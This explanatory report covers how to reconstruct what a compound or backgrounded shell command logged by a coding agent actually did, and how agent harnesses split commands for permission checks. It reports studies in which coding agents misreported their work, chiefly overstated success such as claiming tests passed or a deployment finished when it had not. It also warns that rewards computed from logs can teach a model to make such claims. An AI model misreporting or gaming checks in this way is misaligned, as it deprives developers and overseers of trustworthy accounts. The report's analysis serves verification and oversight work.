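# Working Out What a Compound Shell Command or Background Job Did

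## What does a logged shell command record, and what does it leave out?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs or send requests over a network. For agents that write software, the main tool is the shell, a program that runs text commands. The agent writes a line, the shell runs it, and the agent chooses its next step from the output. A log records the line and the result. Any later attempt to work out what the agent did, whether by a developer, a security team or a grading program, has to start from that log. But one line can hold many commands, and the log usually records a single result for all of them.

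Coding agents do much of their work through shell calls. For *RECEIPT*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected the session logs of six developers who build a commercial document-review product with Claude Code and Codex. Of the 91,469 tool calls in those logs, 52,953 (58%) went to a shell. In their survey *Terminal Agents*, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) say the shell suits language models because commands, output and error messages are all text, which is what the models read and write.

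### Shells, commands and processes

The GNU manual for Bash, the usual shell on Linux, describes a shell as both a command interpreter and a programming language. A string sent to a shell can therefore be a single command or a small program with conditions in it.

A *simple command* is one program with its arguments, such as `git add -A`, where `git` is the program and the rest are arguments. To run one, the shell usually starts a *process*, which is a running instance of a program with its own memory, current directory and identifying number. The shell carries out some simple commands, called *builtins*, itself, without starting a process. `cd`, which changes the current directory, has to be a builtin because a separate process could change only its own directory, not the shell's. Counting processes is therefore a poor way to count commands, since `cd` starts none, while `npm test` starts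 npm, which then starts whatever test program the project uses.

When a process ends, it returns a number, called the *exit status*, to the process that started it. GNU limits this number to eight bits, so it ranges from 0 to 255. By convention, 0 means success and anything else means failure, but programs don't have to follow this, because each program's author decides what it returns. *Quine* (2026), which describes a design that runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process, lists the other channels between a process and the outside: arguments, which are fixed at the start; standard input, for data; standard output, for results; and standard error, for diagnostic messages.

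In this report, a *compound command* is any string that contains more than one simple command, though the Bash manual reserves the term for loops, conditionals and groups. Operators join the commands, and GNU's *Lists of Commands* gives the rules for most of them. After a semicolon, the shell waits for one command to end and then runs the next. With `&&` it runs the next only if the previous one returned 0, and with `||` only if it returned a nonzero status. With `&` after a command, the shell runs it in the background and moves on without waiting for it. A single vertical bar (`|`) makes a *pipeline*, in which the output of one command becomes the input of another.

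An *operation* is something that took place, such as a program starting, a file changing or a message being sent. A command in a string is only a request for an operation. If the shell never reaches `rm old.txt`, the log still contains the command even though the corresponding operation never happened.

### From the model to the log entry

*From model to agent*, an OpenAI engineering post by Xu, Zhang and Arunachalam (2026), explains that the model only proposes a *tool call*, a structured message that names a tool and gives its input. For a shell tool, the input is a command string. The *harness*, the software around the model that runs its tool calls, passes the string to a shell, collects the output and returns it to the model. Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who write their own harness, divides the work the same way. Its list of common patterns includes `npm install &&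 npm run build` and a chain of three git commands, so compound strings are ordinary usage and not a sign that an agent is trying to hide something.

The guide also shows how a harness can detect where the output of a command string ends. Its sample code keeps one Bash process alive for the whole session. After each string, the code sends a second command that prints a random marker line, and it treats everything that arrives before the marker as the string's output. Results and error messages arrive in one stream, in the order they appeared. If a string contains several simple commands, nothing in the stream marks where the output of one ends and the next begins.

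Harnesses differ in what they log. OpenAI's *Shell* describes two records for each run, one with the requested commands and one with the output and how the run ended. Microsoft, which offers the same interface on its cloud service, lists the fields in full. The first record holds a list of commands, a time limit and a cap on output, and the second holds standard output, standard error and an exit code. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, records somewhat more. HexDocs' *Codex.Items.CommandExecution*, which documents a programming library for Codex, lists the command string, the aggregated output, an exit code, the duration, the working directory and a state such as "completed" or "failed". Anthropic's sample audit log records the least. It writes the time and the command string before the command runs, so that a command that hangs still leaves a trace, and the first 200 characters of output afterwards.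 It has no field for an exit status.

Long output is usually truncated. OpenAI's service can return the beginning and end, with a note of how much is missing from the middle. In Claude Code, according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, the model receives a successful result in full up to roughly 30,000 characters; for a longer one, it gets a short preview and the path to a saved file. For a failed result, it gets about 10,000 characters, taken from the beginning and end, and no saved file. When a chain of commands produces the output, dropping the middle removes what the commands in the middle of the chain printed.

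A typical entry holds the command string, the combined output (perhaps shortened), one exit status and the times. Interpreting it also depends on earlier entries. Claude Code carries a change of directory over to later commands if the new directory is within those the user has opened to it, but it does not carry over environment variables, the named settings that programs read when they start. The persistent session in Anthropic's guide keeps both. The same string can therefore act on different files in two harnesses, and a reader who has only one entry may not be able to tell which files the command acted on.

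### One string, seven commands, four claims

Suppose that an agent has fixed a bug in a web application and sends this string to the shell:

```
cd app && npm ci && npm test | tee test.log; git add -A && git commit -m "fix"; nohup ./deploy.sh > deploy.log 2>&1 &
```

It holds seven simple commands. Here is what each is meant to do.

1. `cd app` moves the shell into the directory `app`, where the application's code is supposed to be.
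2. `npm ci` installs the outside software packages that the application needs, in the exact versions that the project lists. (npm is the standard package manager for JavaScript.)
3. `npm test` runs the project's tests.
4. `tee test.log` receives the output of the tests, saves a copy in the file `test.log` and passes the text on, so that it also appears in the result.
5. `git add -A` selects all changed files for the next commit. Git is the program that keeps the history of the code, and a commit is one saved step in that history.
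6. `git commit -m "fix"` saves the selected changes as a commit with the message "fix".
7. `nohup ./deploy.sh` runs the script `deploy.sh`, which should put the new version into service. `nohup` is a wrapper, a command whose job is to run another command; this one shields the script from the signal that would normally end it when the terminal closes. The rest of the line sends all the script's output to the file `deploy.log` and puts the script in the background.

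The log entry shows exit status 0. The agent then reports that it installed the dependencies, that the tests pass, and that it committed the fix and deployed.

### Three gaps between the string and the events

In *RECEIPT*, Boyang Yang and colleagues separate three views of a tool call: what the process does, what the harness records and what the agent reports. Someone checking the four claims has the harness's record and the agent's report, but needs to know what the process did. There are three gaps between the recorded command string and what happened when it ran.

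The entry does not record which commands ran. `npm ci` and `git commit` each run only if a condition is met, and the entry does not record whether it was. (What each condition covers depends on how the shell parses and groups the operators.) The text `npm ci` is in the log whether or not npm started. The Codex record even has a "declined" state, presumably for a request that a user or a rule turned down, in which case the log contains the whole string although none of it ran. A string can also set off far more than it names. What `./deploy.sh` does depends on the contents of the file. It might upload a build, restart a server and delete the previous release, or it might only print a line. If the agent edits the script an hour later, a reader who opens it the next day sees different instructions from the ones that ran.

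Each command that ran to its end returned a status showing whether it succeeded, but the entry has room for only one. Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026), in *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, describe a case similar to the `npm test | tee` example. They gave agents small bugs to fix in pyflow, a program for analysing code, whose instruction file for agents named a test folder that no longer existed. The agents ran the documented test command in 78 of 80 runs, and it found no tests. But the agents had piped its output through `tail`, a program that prints only the last lines of what it receives, and the shell reported success. In 19 of the 40 runs with the model Claude Sonnet 5.5, the first check of the fix tested nothing. In the case that Mehtiyev and colleagues trace call by call, the output did reveal the problem, so the text can contain evidence that the status lacks. That agent needed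 two more attempts to get a real test run.

Even a single command can return exit status 0 without doing what was asked. *RECEIPT* tested commands that ask a question before they act, such as "delete these files?". Seven of the eight harnesses tested close a command's input when no terminal is attached, so the program reaches the end of its input instead of getting an answer, and falls back on its default. Under those conditions, 18 of 156 invocations (11.5%) returned 0 without performing the requested action. For example, `docker system prune` removed nothing, and `rm -i` left the files in place. The researchers chose these invocations because they ask questions, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate for shell commands in general, but it does show that the failure occurs with common tools. *RECEIPT* calls this a *false return* and uses *false success* for an agent's claim of completion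 that fails verification.

Finally, a log entry leaves out whatever happens after the harness stops collecting output, which for a background command may be long before the work is over. `deploy.sh` could fail after a second, finish after ten minutes or hang until somebody restarts the machine, and the entry would look the same in all three cases, because the script's output goes to `deploy.log` and not into the result. Agents run into this problem too. In the developers' logs that Boyang Yang and colleagues studied, the agents issued 2,910 commands that only checked whether a process was still alive.

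*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, describes a real counterpart to the fourth claim, found in a collection of conversations between developers and agents. The agent had pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The records contained a healthy result, but it listed an older commit. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started.

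### Why automatic checks depend on the gaps

Agents misreport their work often enough that their reports need checking. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real sessions and extracted 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, and that share grew over time while the overall rate of episodes fell. The count includes only problems that developers noticed and objected to in writing. Wenhao Yang and colleagues avoided that limit by sampling 435 work reports and comparing each with the records behind it. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37.24%).

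When agents' reports are wrong, they tend to overstate success. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compared final reports with recorded actions and found nine reports that the records contradicted. All nine claimed the work was complete, while none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure contradicted the record. In one of the nine, the model GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a finished program that differed from every version it had run.

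Programs increasingly compare agents' reports with their logs, since few people have time to check every one. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log and counts, among other things, the runs in which the agent claims passing tests but ran none. This count requires a rule for deciding whether tests ran. If the rule only requires `npm test` to appear somewhere in a logged string, the agent in the example gets credit whether or not the tests ran. If the rule also requires exit status 0, the agent still gets credit, even though that status may have come from another command.

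In training, an error of this sort can change the model's behavior as well as distort a statistic, because reinforcement learning makes whatever earns a high score more frequent. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a reward computed from a logged summary can credit work the agent never did. A model rewarded for writing "I deployed" on the basis of a closed log entry learns to write it whether or not a deployment happened. Conversely, a checker that marks true claims as false because the evidence lies outside the entry teaches the model to report less work than it did. Wenhao Yang and colleagues therefore propose testing evaluators on three reports of the same work, one overstated, one faithful and one hedged too far, and scoring the report separately from the task.

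In daily use there may be no later check. A developer accepts the change based on the report, or another agent continues the task from it and builds on a deployment that never finished. Even when someone goes back to the records, they do not always settle the question. Wenhao Yang and colleagues collected 395 disputed claims, each of which the agent had already admitted or corrected when challenged. Of these, 56 stayed unresolved because the records did not establish the state of the work.

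## How is a shell string divided into separate commands?

A check that searches logged strings for `npm test` matches when an agent runs the tests, but also when it runs `echo "npm test"` or mentions `npm test` in a commit message. To tell these cases apart, the check has to divide the string the way the shell does. The shell groups the characters into words and operators, then groups those into commands according to a grammar. It does both before it runs anything on the line, so someone who has only the log can usually repeat the process.

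### Words and operators

The operators include `;`, `&`, `&&`, `||`, `|`, parentheses, and redirection symbols such as `>`. Nearly everything else is a word. A space or an operator ends a word, unless quotes or a backslash protect it. In `git commit -m "fix; retest"`, the quoted text is a single word and its semicolon is an ordinary character. Single quotes protect everything inside them. Double quotes protect spaces and operators, but the shell still replaces variables and runs any `$(...)` command inside them.

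Quotes do not mark where a shell word begins or ends. *Having Fun With 31.521 Shell Scripts* (Jeannerod, Régis-Gianas and Treinen, 2017) gives the example `BAR='foo'"ba"r`, which the shell treats as one word, though most programming languages would break it into five pieces.

The role of a word also depends on its position. In `CC=gcc make`, the first word sets a variable for the program `make`, while in `make CC=cc`, `CC=cc` is an argument. `for` begins a loop at the start of a command, but in `ls for i in a b` it names a file to list. Even a newline has four possible roles. A program therefore can't classify all the words first and then work out the grammar, as parsers for most languages do.

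### Pipelines, AND-OR lists and separators

GNU ranks the operators by how tightly they bind. `|` binds most tightly and joins simple commands into a pipeline. `&&` and `||` come next, with equal precedence, and join pipelines into an AND-OR list. `;` and `&` bind least tightly, also with equal precedence, and separate AND-OR lists. A newline between commands works like a semicolon.

Applied to the seven-command example, these rules give the following *syntax tree*, the nested structure that a parser builds from a string:

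```
whole string
├── AND-OR list
│   ├── cd app
│   ├── && npm ci
│   └── && pipeline
│          ├── npm test
│          └── | tee test.log
├── ; AND-OR list
│   ├── git add -A
│   └── && git commit -m "fix"
└── ; AND-OR list, in the background because of the final &
    └── nohup ./deploy.sh
           redirections: > deploy.log  2>&1
```

Three of the seven commands, `cd app`, `git add -A` and `nohup ./deploy.sh`, have no condition attached, so the shell will try to run all three unless something ends the shell first. `npm ci` runs only if `cd app` succeeded, and the pipeline of `npm test` and `tee` runs only if `npm ci` succeeded. `git commit` depends only on the result of `git add -A`.

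So the commit and the deployment don't depend on the tests, and if the tests fail, the shell still commits and starts the deployment script. If the directory `app` doesn't exist, the shell skips the installation and the tests, then runs git and looks for `deploy.sh` in the directory it started in. The agent's report that it tested, committed and deployed wrongly suggests that each step depended on the one before.

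The shell groups the commands in an AND-OR list from the left. In `test -d app || mkdir app && cd app`, the first command succeeds if the directory `app` already exists, and otherwise `mkdir app` tries to create it. If either succeeds, `cd app` runs, so the shell enters `app` whether the directory already existed or was just created. In C and JavaScript, `&&` binds more tightly than `||`, so someone who reads the string by those rules will conclude that the shell doesn't change directory when `app` already exists, and will assign every later command to the wrong directory.

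The final `&` applies to the AND-OR list just before it, which in the example is only the `nohup` command. If the agent had written `&&` instead of the last semicolon, both git commands would also have run in the background, and the harness could have closed the log entry before the commit was made.

POSIX, the standard that most Unix shells broadly follow, was unclear about how much of a line `&` puts in the background. In the bug report *"asynchronous list" description uses "command" instead of "AND-OR list"*, Chazelas pointed out that shells treat the whole AND-OR list in `a && b || c &` as one background unit, although the standard's section on background execution mentioned only a "command". The one exception Chazelas knew of was zsh, which puts only the last pipeline in the background. Under the wording proposed in reply, the shell runs the whole list in a *subshell*, a copy of the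 shell in a separate process. Directory changes in a subshell are lost when it ends, so after `cd app && npm start &` the main shell is still in its old directory.

### Commands inside other commands

Parentheses also create a subshell, while braces only group commands. In `(cd app && npm ci); git add -A`, git runs in the original directory. With braces, as in `{ cd app && npm ci; }; git add -A`, it runs in `app` if `cd` succeeded. According to GNU's *Pipelines*, Bash also runs each part of a multi-command pipeline in its own subshell, though one option can keep the last part in the main shell. `cd app | tee log.txt` therefore does not change the main shell's directory.

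The same manual page describes two reserved words that can precede a pipeline: `!`, which reverses the pipeline's exit status, and `time`, which measures how long the pipeline takes. In `time npm test | tee test.log`, Bash times both programs together. A tool that assumes the first word of every command is a program would wrongly report that Bash ran a program called `time`.

Loops and conditionals contain lists of commands. The loop `for f in *.log; do rm "$f"; done` contains one `rm`, but the shell runs it once for each matching file. A function definition such as `release() { ./deploy.sh; }` runs nothing. The script runs only when a later command calls `release`, and in a session that stays open, that call may be in a different log entry from the definition.

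Unlike these forms, *command substitution* puts a command inside an argument. In `git commit -m "built $(date)"`, the shell runs `date` first and inserts its output into the message. The abstract syntax that Greenberg and Blatt (2019) present in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell* has two main categories, commands and words. Commands contain words, which can themselves contain commands, so the nesting has no limit. A substitution can also be conditional. With `${VERSION:-$(git describe)}`, the shell runs `git describe` only if `VERSION` is unset or empty.

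A *here-document* supplies several lines of text to a command as its input:

```
cat > notes.txt << EOF
rm -rf build
Written on $(date)
EOF
```

Here the shell runs `date` and `cat`. It does not run `rm`, because that line is only text being saved to `notes.txt`. If the agent had put quotes around the first `EOF`, the shell wouldn't have run `date` either. But if the first line had been `bash << EOF`, a second shell would have read the text as commands and deleted `build`. Agents often create files this way, so a log can contain many lines that look like commands but never ran.

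### Three ways to parse a logged string

The crudest method is to cut the text wherever an operator appears. The table compares the result with what Bash does.

| Logged text | After cutting at operators | What Bash does |
|---|---|---|
| `git commit -m "clean up; rm -rf build"` | `git commit -m "clean up` and `rm -rf build"` | Runs git once |
| `./deploy.sh > deploy.log 2>&1` | `./deploy.sh > deploy.log 2>` and `1` | Runs the script once |
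| `echo "$(rm old.txt)"` | One command, `echo` | Runs `rm`, then `echo` |
| `[[ -f a && -f b ]]` | `[[ -f a` and `-f b ]]` | Makes one test with two conditions |

In the first row, the method misreads a harmless commit message as a deletion. In the third, it misses a real deletion. More elaborate search patterns help with simple quotes, but not with nesting in general. Jeannerod and colleagues point out that recognizing one `$(...)` inside another requires a parser that tracks depth, which an ordinary regular expression can't do.

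A grammar-based parser builds the tree without running anything. Guix's *Python parser for bash* describes one such tool, bashlex, as a Python port of Bash's own parser, with most of the code carried over directly from C. Another, tree-sitter-bash, belongs to tree-sitter, a parsing system for code editors. Code in an editor is often half-typed, so tree-sitter returns a tree even for text that contains errors, and users of the tree have to check for the places marked as errors. Docs.rs' *bash-ast 0.8.21* documents a library built on tree-sitter-bash for permission checks and similar analysis. The library returns an error when it encounters a kind of node it doesn't recognize, instead of dropping the node. A tool for checking logs should do the same, since a dropped node could be the command in question.

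Jeannerod and colleagues built a parser, later named Morbig, that takes its grammar directly from the POSIX standard. When a word such as `for` might be a keyword, the parser tries that reading first. If that produces a syntax error, it goes back and treats the word as ordinary text. The team tested it on the scripts that the Linux distribution Debian runs when it installs or removes software. It parsed 31,484 of 31,521 (99.88%), in 12 milliseconds each on average. The researchers note that a successful parse doesn't prove that the syntax tree is right. A developer can check the tree by comparing it with the one from the shell's own parser. According to *Rable*'s GitHub page, a Python parser called Parable does this against Bash, with a suite of 1,604 tests.

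The remaining method is to use the shell's own parser. Greenberg and Blatt did this for Smoosh, a working shell built from a formal definition of the shell language. They extracted the parser of dash, the default system shell on Debian and Ubuntu, as a library. The library parses strings exactly as dash does, including where dash is wrong. For example, it can't handle multibyte characters, such as accented letters, correctly. It also doesn't support the double-bracket tests that Bash and other shells have added to the language, so it would split the string in the last row of the table at `&&`, as the crude method does. This method is only safe if the parser belongs to the shell that ran the string, and a log entry may not name that shell.

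Even when shells agree on the tree, they can disagree about what to run. Greenberg and Blatt ran several shells through the 418 tests of the official POSIX suite that do not depend on language settings. Bash failed four and dash failed 20. They also give this example, on which the standard takes no position:

```
f() { break; echo hi; }; while true; do f; break; done
```

In most shells, the `break` inside the function doesn't affect the loop outside it, so the shell runs `echo hi`. In zsh and in the old version of Bash that came with Apple's OS X, `break` ends the loop and `echo` never runs.

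A grammar-based parser for the right shell is the sensible default for agent logs. When it fails to parse a string, the commands in that string should count as unknown, not absent.

### Wrappers

In the example's parse tree, the program in the last list is `nohup`, and `deploy.sh` is only an argument. This parse is grammatically correct, but the agent's claim is about `deploy.sh`. `nohup` is a wrapper, and no shell grammar distinguishes wrappers from other programs.

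To get to the inner command, a tool needs a list of wrappers and, for each one, a description of its own options. With `sudo -u web timeout 60 npm test`, it would proceed like this:

1. `sudo`, which runs a command as another user, is on the list. Its option `-u` takes a value, so the tool skips `-u web`.
2. `timeout`, which stops a command after a set time, is also on the list. Its first argument is the time limit, so the tool skips `60`.
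3. `npm` is not on the list, so the inner command is `npm test`.

If the description of `sudo` omitted that `-u` takes a value, the tool would report `web` as the program in `sudo -u web`. The tool also has to keep wrappers such as `sudo` and `timeout` in its result, because they affect what happened. For example, `timeout` may have stopped the tests halfway through.

`sh -c` and `bash -c` take a whole shell string as an argument, so the tool has to parse that string separately. For example, `bash -c 'cd app && npm ci'` is one simple command whose argument contains two more. `xargs` is even harder to handle because it builds commands from its input. In `git ls-files | xargs rm`, git supplies the names of the files to delete at run time, and they don't appear in the log.

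*Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*, by Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues, describes SaSh, a tool that looks for dangerous mistakes in shell scripts without running them. SaSh has to deal with both problems. It gives `sudo` the same effect as the command inside it. It treats `xargs` as a loop and simulates three rounds with unknown arguments, which is enough to catch a script that moves several files onto the same name, but not to find out which files a past command deleted. Coding agents' permission systems also need lists of wrappers, and each product makes its own.

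### What no reading of the text can settle

After parsing a command and before running it, the shell performs *expansion*, which replaces parts of the words with other text. Greenberg and Blatt list seven kinds of expansion, in four stages. The shell first fills in home directories, variables, command substitutions and arithmetic. It then splits the results at spaces, replaces file patterns with matching names, and removes the quotes.

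The shell parses a string before expanding variables, so a variable's value can't add an operator to the parse tree. If `x` holds `a; rm b`, then `echo $x` prints that text and deletes nothing. But the value can change the number and content of a command's arguments, or even supply the program's name. If `x` holds `a b`, then `ls $x` looks for two files, `a` and `b`, while `ls "$x"` looks for one file named `a b`.

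A bug in the Linux version of the game platform Steam shows how much can depend on a value. The updater stored its own directory in a variable:

```
STEAMROOT="$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"
```

`$0` is the path used to start the script, and `${0%/*}` is that path without its last slash and anything after it. When someone ran the script as `/opt/steam/update.sh`, the shell entered `/opt/steam` and stored that path in `STEAMROOT`. A later line, `rm -rf "$STEAMROOT/"*`, then emptied the directory, as the developers intended. But when someone ran it as `update.sh`, there was no slash to remove, so `cd` tried to enter a file and failed, `&&` skipped the `echo`, and `STEAMROOT` stayed empty. Although the script's text and syntax tree were the same in both cases, the later line now became `rm -rf /*`, which deletes every file on the machine that the user has permission to delete.

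File patterns raise the same difficulty. `rm *.log` deletes the files that match when the command runs, and a directory listing from the next day can't show which files those were. In Smoosh's syntax tree, the asterisk is an ordinary character in a string, because the shell searches for matching files later, using the results of the earlier expansions.

Two features can change which commands the string contains. An *alias* is a short name that the shell replaces with other text before it parses a command. Jeannerod and colleagues use aliases to prove that no program can correctly split every shell script into words without running it. Roughly, they suppose that a script defines the alias `x` as `ls` if some program succeeds and as nothing if it fails, and that a later line begins with `x for`. If the program succeeds, `for` is an argument of `ls`, but if it fails, `for` starts a loop. Choosing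 the right reading requires knowing whether an arbitrary program will succeed, which no general method can determine.

The problem is smaller in practice. It disappears if a script defines aliases only at its top level, outside loops and conditionals. According to Debian's *MORBIG(1)*, Morbig applies top-level aliases and reports an error for any others. A command in a log, though, may use an alias defined in an earlier entry or in an unrecorded startup file.

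The other feature is `eval`, which joins its arguments into a string and runs the result as a new command. If the log shows only `eval "$NEXT"`, a reader can't tell what ran without recovering the value of `NEXT`. SaSh analyzes the command passed to `eval` only when it can determine the whole argument in advance.

Both features were rare in the Debian scripts, which used `alias` twice and `eval` 42 times. *Morbig* (Régis-Gianas, Jeannerod and Treinen, 2018) accordingly claims to cover only a "well-defined and realistic subset" of the shell language. But people write Debian's scripts in advance, under a detailed policy, while agents write commands as they go. The whole Debian collection used `&` to start a background command eight times, and the example string alone does so once. The 99.88% success rate shows that nearly complete parsing is possible for ordinary scripts, but it doesn't give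 the rate for agents' logs.

Working out what a parsed script would do is harder than parsing it. *Analysing installation scenarios of Debian packages* (Becker, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2020) describes the CoLiS project, which used Morbig to parse Debian's scripts and then translated them into a simpler language with precisely defined behavior. The translator rejected 23% of the scripts, for reasons that included file patterns and some uses of variables and redirection. CoLiS traced how each remaining script would change a model of the file system. This was possible only because the researchers had written a description of what each common command does with each combination of options. The project reported more than 150 violations of Debian's policy. In one package, for example, a script would fail if a certain configuration file was a directory, because plain `rm` can't remove directories.

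SaSh goes further in some respects, and found 115 of 116 known bugs in a set of 61 real scripts. But it relies on two assumptions that suit a search for bugs. It assumes that each command succeeds unless the script tests for failure, and it treats background commands as if the shell waited for them. Someone checking an agent's report can't assume either, because they are often trying to establish whether a command succeeded or had finished.

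All of these systems stop at the point where the shell runs another program. Smoosh can simulate the operating system so that a user can watch the shell expand and run a script step by step. In this mode it can follow data from one subshell to another, but it can't run external programs, because the rules of the shell language don't cover what those programs do. SaSh treats a command as having no effect if it has no description of that command.

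In the example, the tree therefore omits most of the work. `npm test` looks up the "test" entry in the project's `package.json`, which is itself a shell string, and passes it to a new shell. That string might start a thousand tests or just run `echo ok`. `npm ci` can run installation scripts that come with the packages, and `git commit` can run a *hook*, a script that git starts automatically before it saves a commit. To include these in the tree, a reader would need all of those files as they were when the command ran, and would have to parse each one.

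Some researchers have responded by analyzing scripts partly while they run. In *Practically Correct, Just-in-Time Shell Script Parallelization*, Kallas, Mustafa and colleagues speed up scripts by running parts of them at the same time, which requires knowing what each part will do. Their system analyzes a script while the shell is running it, since variables and files then have definite contents. In *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again*, Lazarek, Jung and colleagues (2025) defend analyzing scripts in advance, but they too monitor the running script where its text is not enough. Neither approach can recover the values a finished command used unless something recorded them at the time.

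## How do coding agents divide commands when deciding what to allow?

Coding agents' harnesses split shell strings before running them to determine which commands need the user's approval. A user might let an agent run tests freely but want to be asked before it deploys, so the harness has to detect a deployment command inside a longer string. Anthropic, OpenAI and GitHub have all published their splitting rules. Someone building a log checker can start from these, but the companies designed them for approving commands before they run, and some of the rules give wrong results when applied afterwards.

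### Claude Code

Claude Code users can write rules for shell commands. An *allow* rule lets matching commands run without approval, an *ask* rule makes Claude Code ask the user first, and a *deny* rule blocks them. For example, `Bash(npm test *)` covers `npm test` with any arguments. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, shell commands in Manual mode need approval by default, except for a built-in set of read-only commands, such as `ls` and `cat`. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that terminal sessions now start in auto mode instead, where a second model, rather than the user, reviews actions. Ask rules still prompt the user in auto mode.

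Claude Code splits a command string at `&&`, `||`, `;`, `|`, `|&`, `&` and newlines. (`|&` pipes error messages as well as ordinary output.) The string runs without a prompt only if every part could run without one on its own. A deny or ask rule applies if any part matches it, even a part inside a subshell, a loop or a command substitution. For example, Anthropic says that an ask rule for `git clean`, which deletes files that git doesn't track, also makes Claude Code ask before running `echo "$(git clean -f)"`.

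Claude Code checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and the first match decides. So if a deny rule covers `git commit`, Claude Code blocks the whole seven-command string, and the tests don't run either.

Before comparing a command with the rules, Claude Code strips these wrappers: `timeout`, `time`, `nice`, `nohup`, `stdbuf`, `command`, `builtin` and `noglob`, plus `xargs` when it has no options. A rule for `npm test` therefore also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. Users can't add to this list. The list excludes programs such as `npx` and `docker exec`, which run a command in a prepared environment, so Anthropic advises users to write rules that name both the program and the command it runs.

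Claude Code also checks where output goes. It treats `> deploy.log` as an edit to `deploy.log` and applies the user's rules for file edits. It does the same for files that `tee` writes. It doesn't check `2>&1`, which sends error messages to the same place as ordinary output and names no file.

If Claude Code can't fully parse a command, it asks for approval. It also asks about any command longer than 10,000 characters.

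Here is how these rules apply to the example string, for a user in Manual mode who has not written any rules:

| Part | What it needs |
|---|---|
| `cd app` | Nothing, if `app` is inside the working directory |
| `npm ci` | Approval |
| `npm test` | Approval |
| `tee test.log` | Approval, and a check on `test.log` |
| `git add -A` | Approval |
| `git commit -m "fix"` | Approval |
| `./deploy.sh`, after Claude Code strips `nohup` | Approval, and a check on `deploy.log` |

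The result is seven commands, the same as in the syntax tree. The user sees one prompt for the whole string and can choose not to be asked again. If they do, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needed approval, up to five. Six parts of the example need approval, so the saved rules can't cover all of them and would be a poor record of what the user approved.

Claude Code asks for permission for two combinations even when it would allow each part alone, and the example contains both. One is a `cd` into a different directory together with git, because git can run hooks it finds there. The other is a `cd` together with a redirection, if Claude Code can't tell which directory the output file will be in. Someone reading the log later has the same difficulty, because `deploy.log` is in `app` if `cd app` succeeded and otherwise in the directory where the shell started.

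The rules change often. In May 2026, Anthropic's *Configure permissions* listed only `xargs` and the first five of the wrappers above, and Claude Code asked about every string that combined `cd` with git, whatever the directory. On November 9, Claude Code started to give `/bin/cp` the same file checks as `cp`, a shorter name for the same program, according to a changelog from Anthropic (2026). Explaining why a logged string ran without a prompt therefore requires knowing which version of Claude Code ran it and the user's rules and mode at the time.

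### Codex

Codex normally runs commands in a *sandbox*, a set of restrictions the operating system places on a process. By default, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a command has no network access and can write only to the active workspace. Codex's command rules control which commands may run outside the sandbox. An `allow` rule lets a command run there without a prompt, a `prompt` rule makes Codex ask first, and a `forbidden` rule blocks the command. OpenAI says in *Running Codex safely* that it uses such rules to let engineers' common, harmless commands run without approval while blocking or reviewing specific dangerous ones.

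A rule consists of the words that a command must start with. In an example from OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule for `gh pr view` matches `gh pr view 7888`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. The rule doesn't match if an option comes between `pr` and `view`, even though the command does the same thing.

When an agent sends Codex a shell string, the command that Codex considers is a call to a shell, with the string as an argument:

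```
["bash", "-lc", "git add -A && git status"]
```

Codex splits a command string only if it is a linear chain of commands made up of plain words and joined by `&&`, `||`, `;` or `|`. It then checks each command against its rules and applies the strictest result to the whole string. If the string contains a variable, a file pattern, a command substitution, a redirection or a loop, Codex doesn't split it and instead checks the entire script as a single call to Bash.

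If the agent sent only `cd app && npm ci && npm test | tee test.log`, Codex would split it into four commands. But the full example string also contains `> deploy.log 2>&1`, so Codex treats it as one script. Codex still wouldn't split it if the redirection were removed, because the final `&` isn't one of the four operators. An allow rule for `npm test` therefore has no effect on this script in Codex, whereas Claude Code would find `npm test` in the same string and apply a rule to it.

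OpenAI calls its rules experimental and warns that they may change, but the limits on splitting were still in place in November 2026. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026), a study of how eight coding agents check commands, describes the same subset of plain words and four operators in Codex version 0.171.0. To measure how often this caution interrupts ordinary work, Li tested Codex's checker with rules that allowed common read-only programs. The checker did not automatically approve 37 of 161 commands (23%) that only read files or settings.

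### GitHub's parser

GitHub's *Bash Command Parser Specification*, a draft from July 2026, describes a simpler design. GitHub uses the parser to check permissions in the Copilot SDK, a toolkit for building agents on its Copilot assistant. The parser splits a string at `&&`, `||`, `|`, `;` and line breaks, unless they are inside quotes or `$(...)`. It skips any variable assignments and words such as `then` and `do` in each segment, then takes the next word as the command's name. It returns a list of the names without duplicates.

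For the example, that list is `cd`, `npm`, `tee`, `git` and `nohup`. The two npm commands appear as one name, as do the two git commands, and `deploy.sh` is missing because the parser doesn't look inside wrappers. The list is enough to tell whether an agent barred from using git is about to use it, but it doesn't show that the agent made a commit.

The parser correctly returns `rm` for the loop `for f in *.log; do rm "$f"; done`, but it returns nothing for `time npm test` because it stops at `time`. It also doesn't split at a single `&`, so its result doesn't show where a background command ends and the next command starts.

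GitHub acknowledges that this isn't a full shell parser. If the parser finds no command name, the permission system must refuse the string unless a rule matches the entire string exactly. GitHub also forbids developers to treat the parser's output as proof that a command is safe.

### Using permission rules to check a log

Much of this work is useful for checking logs. Claude Code's separators cover the main ways to join commands, and it also looks inside substitutions and loops, where it finds commands that a simpler search would miss. Its checks on redirections and `tee` show where to look for evidence, which in the example is `test.log` and `deploy.log`.

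GitHub's method of testing a parser is also worth copying. The specification requires 15 basic tests, plus others generated by altering a string in ways that should leave the result unchanged. For example, putting spaces around an operator or adding a redirection at the end shouldn't change the names. Moving an operator inside quotes should leave a single segment. A developer can apply such tests to thousands of logged strings without first working out the correct answer for each.

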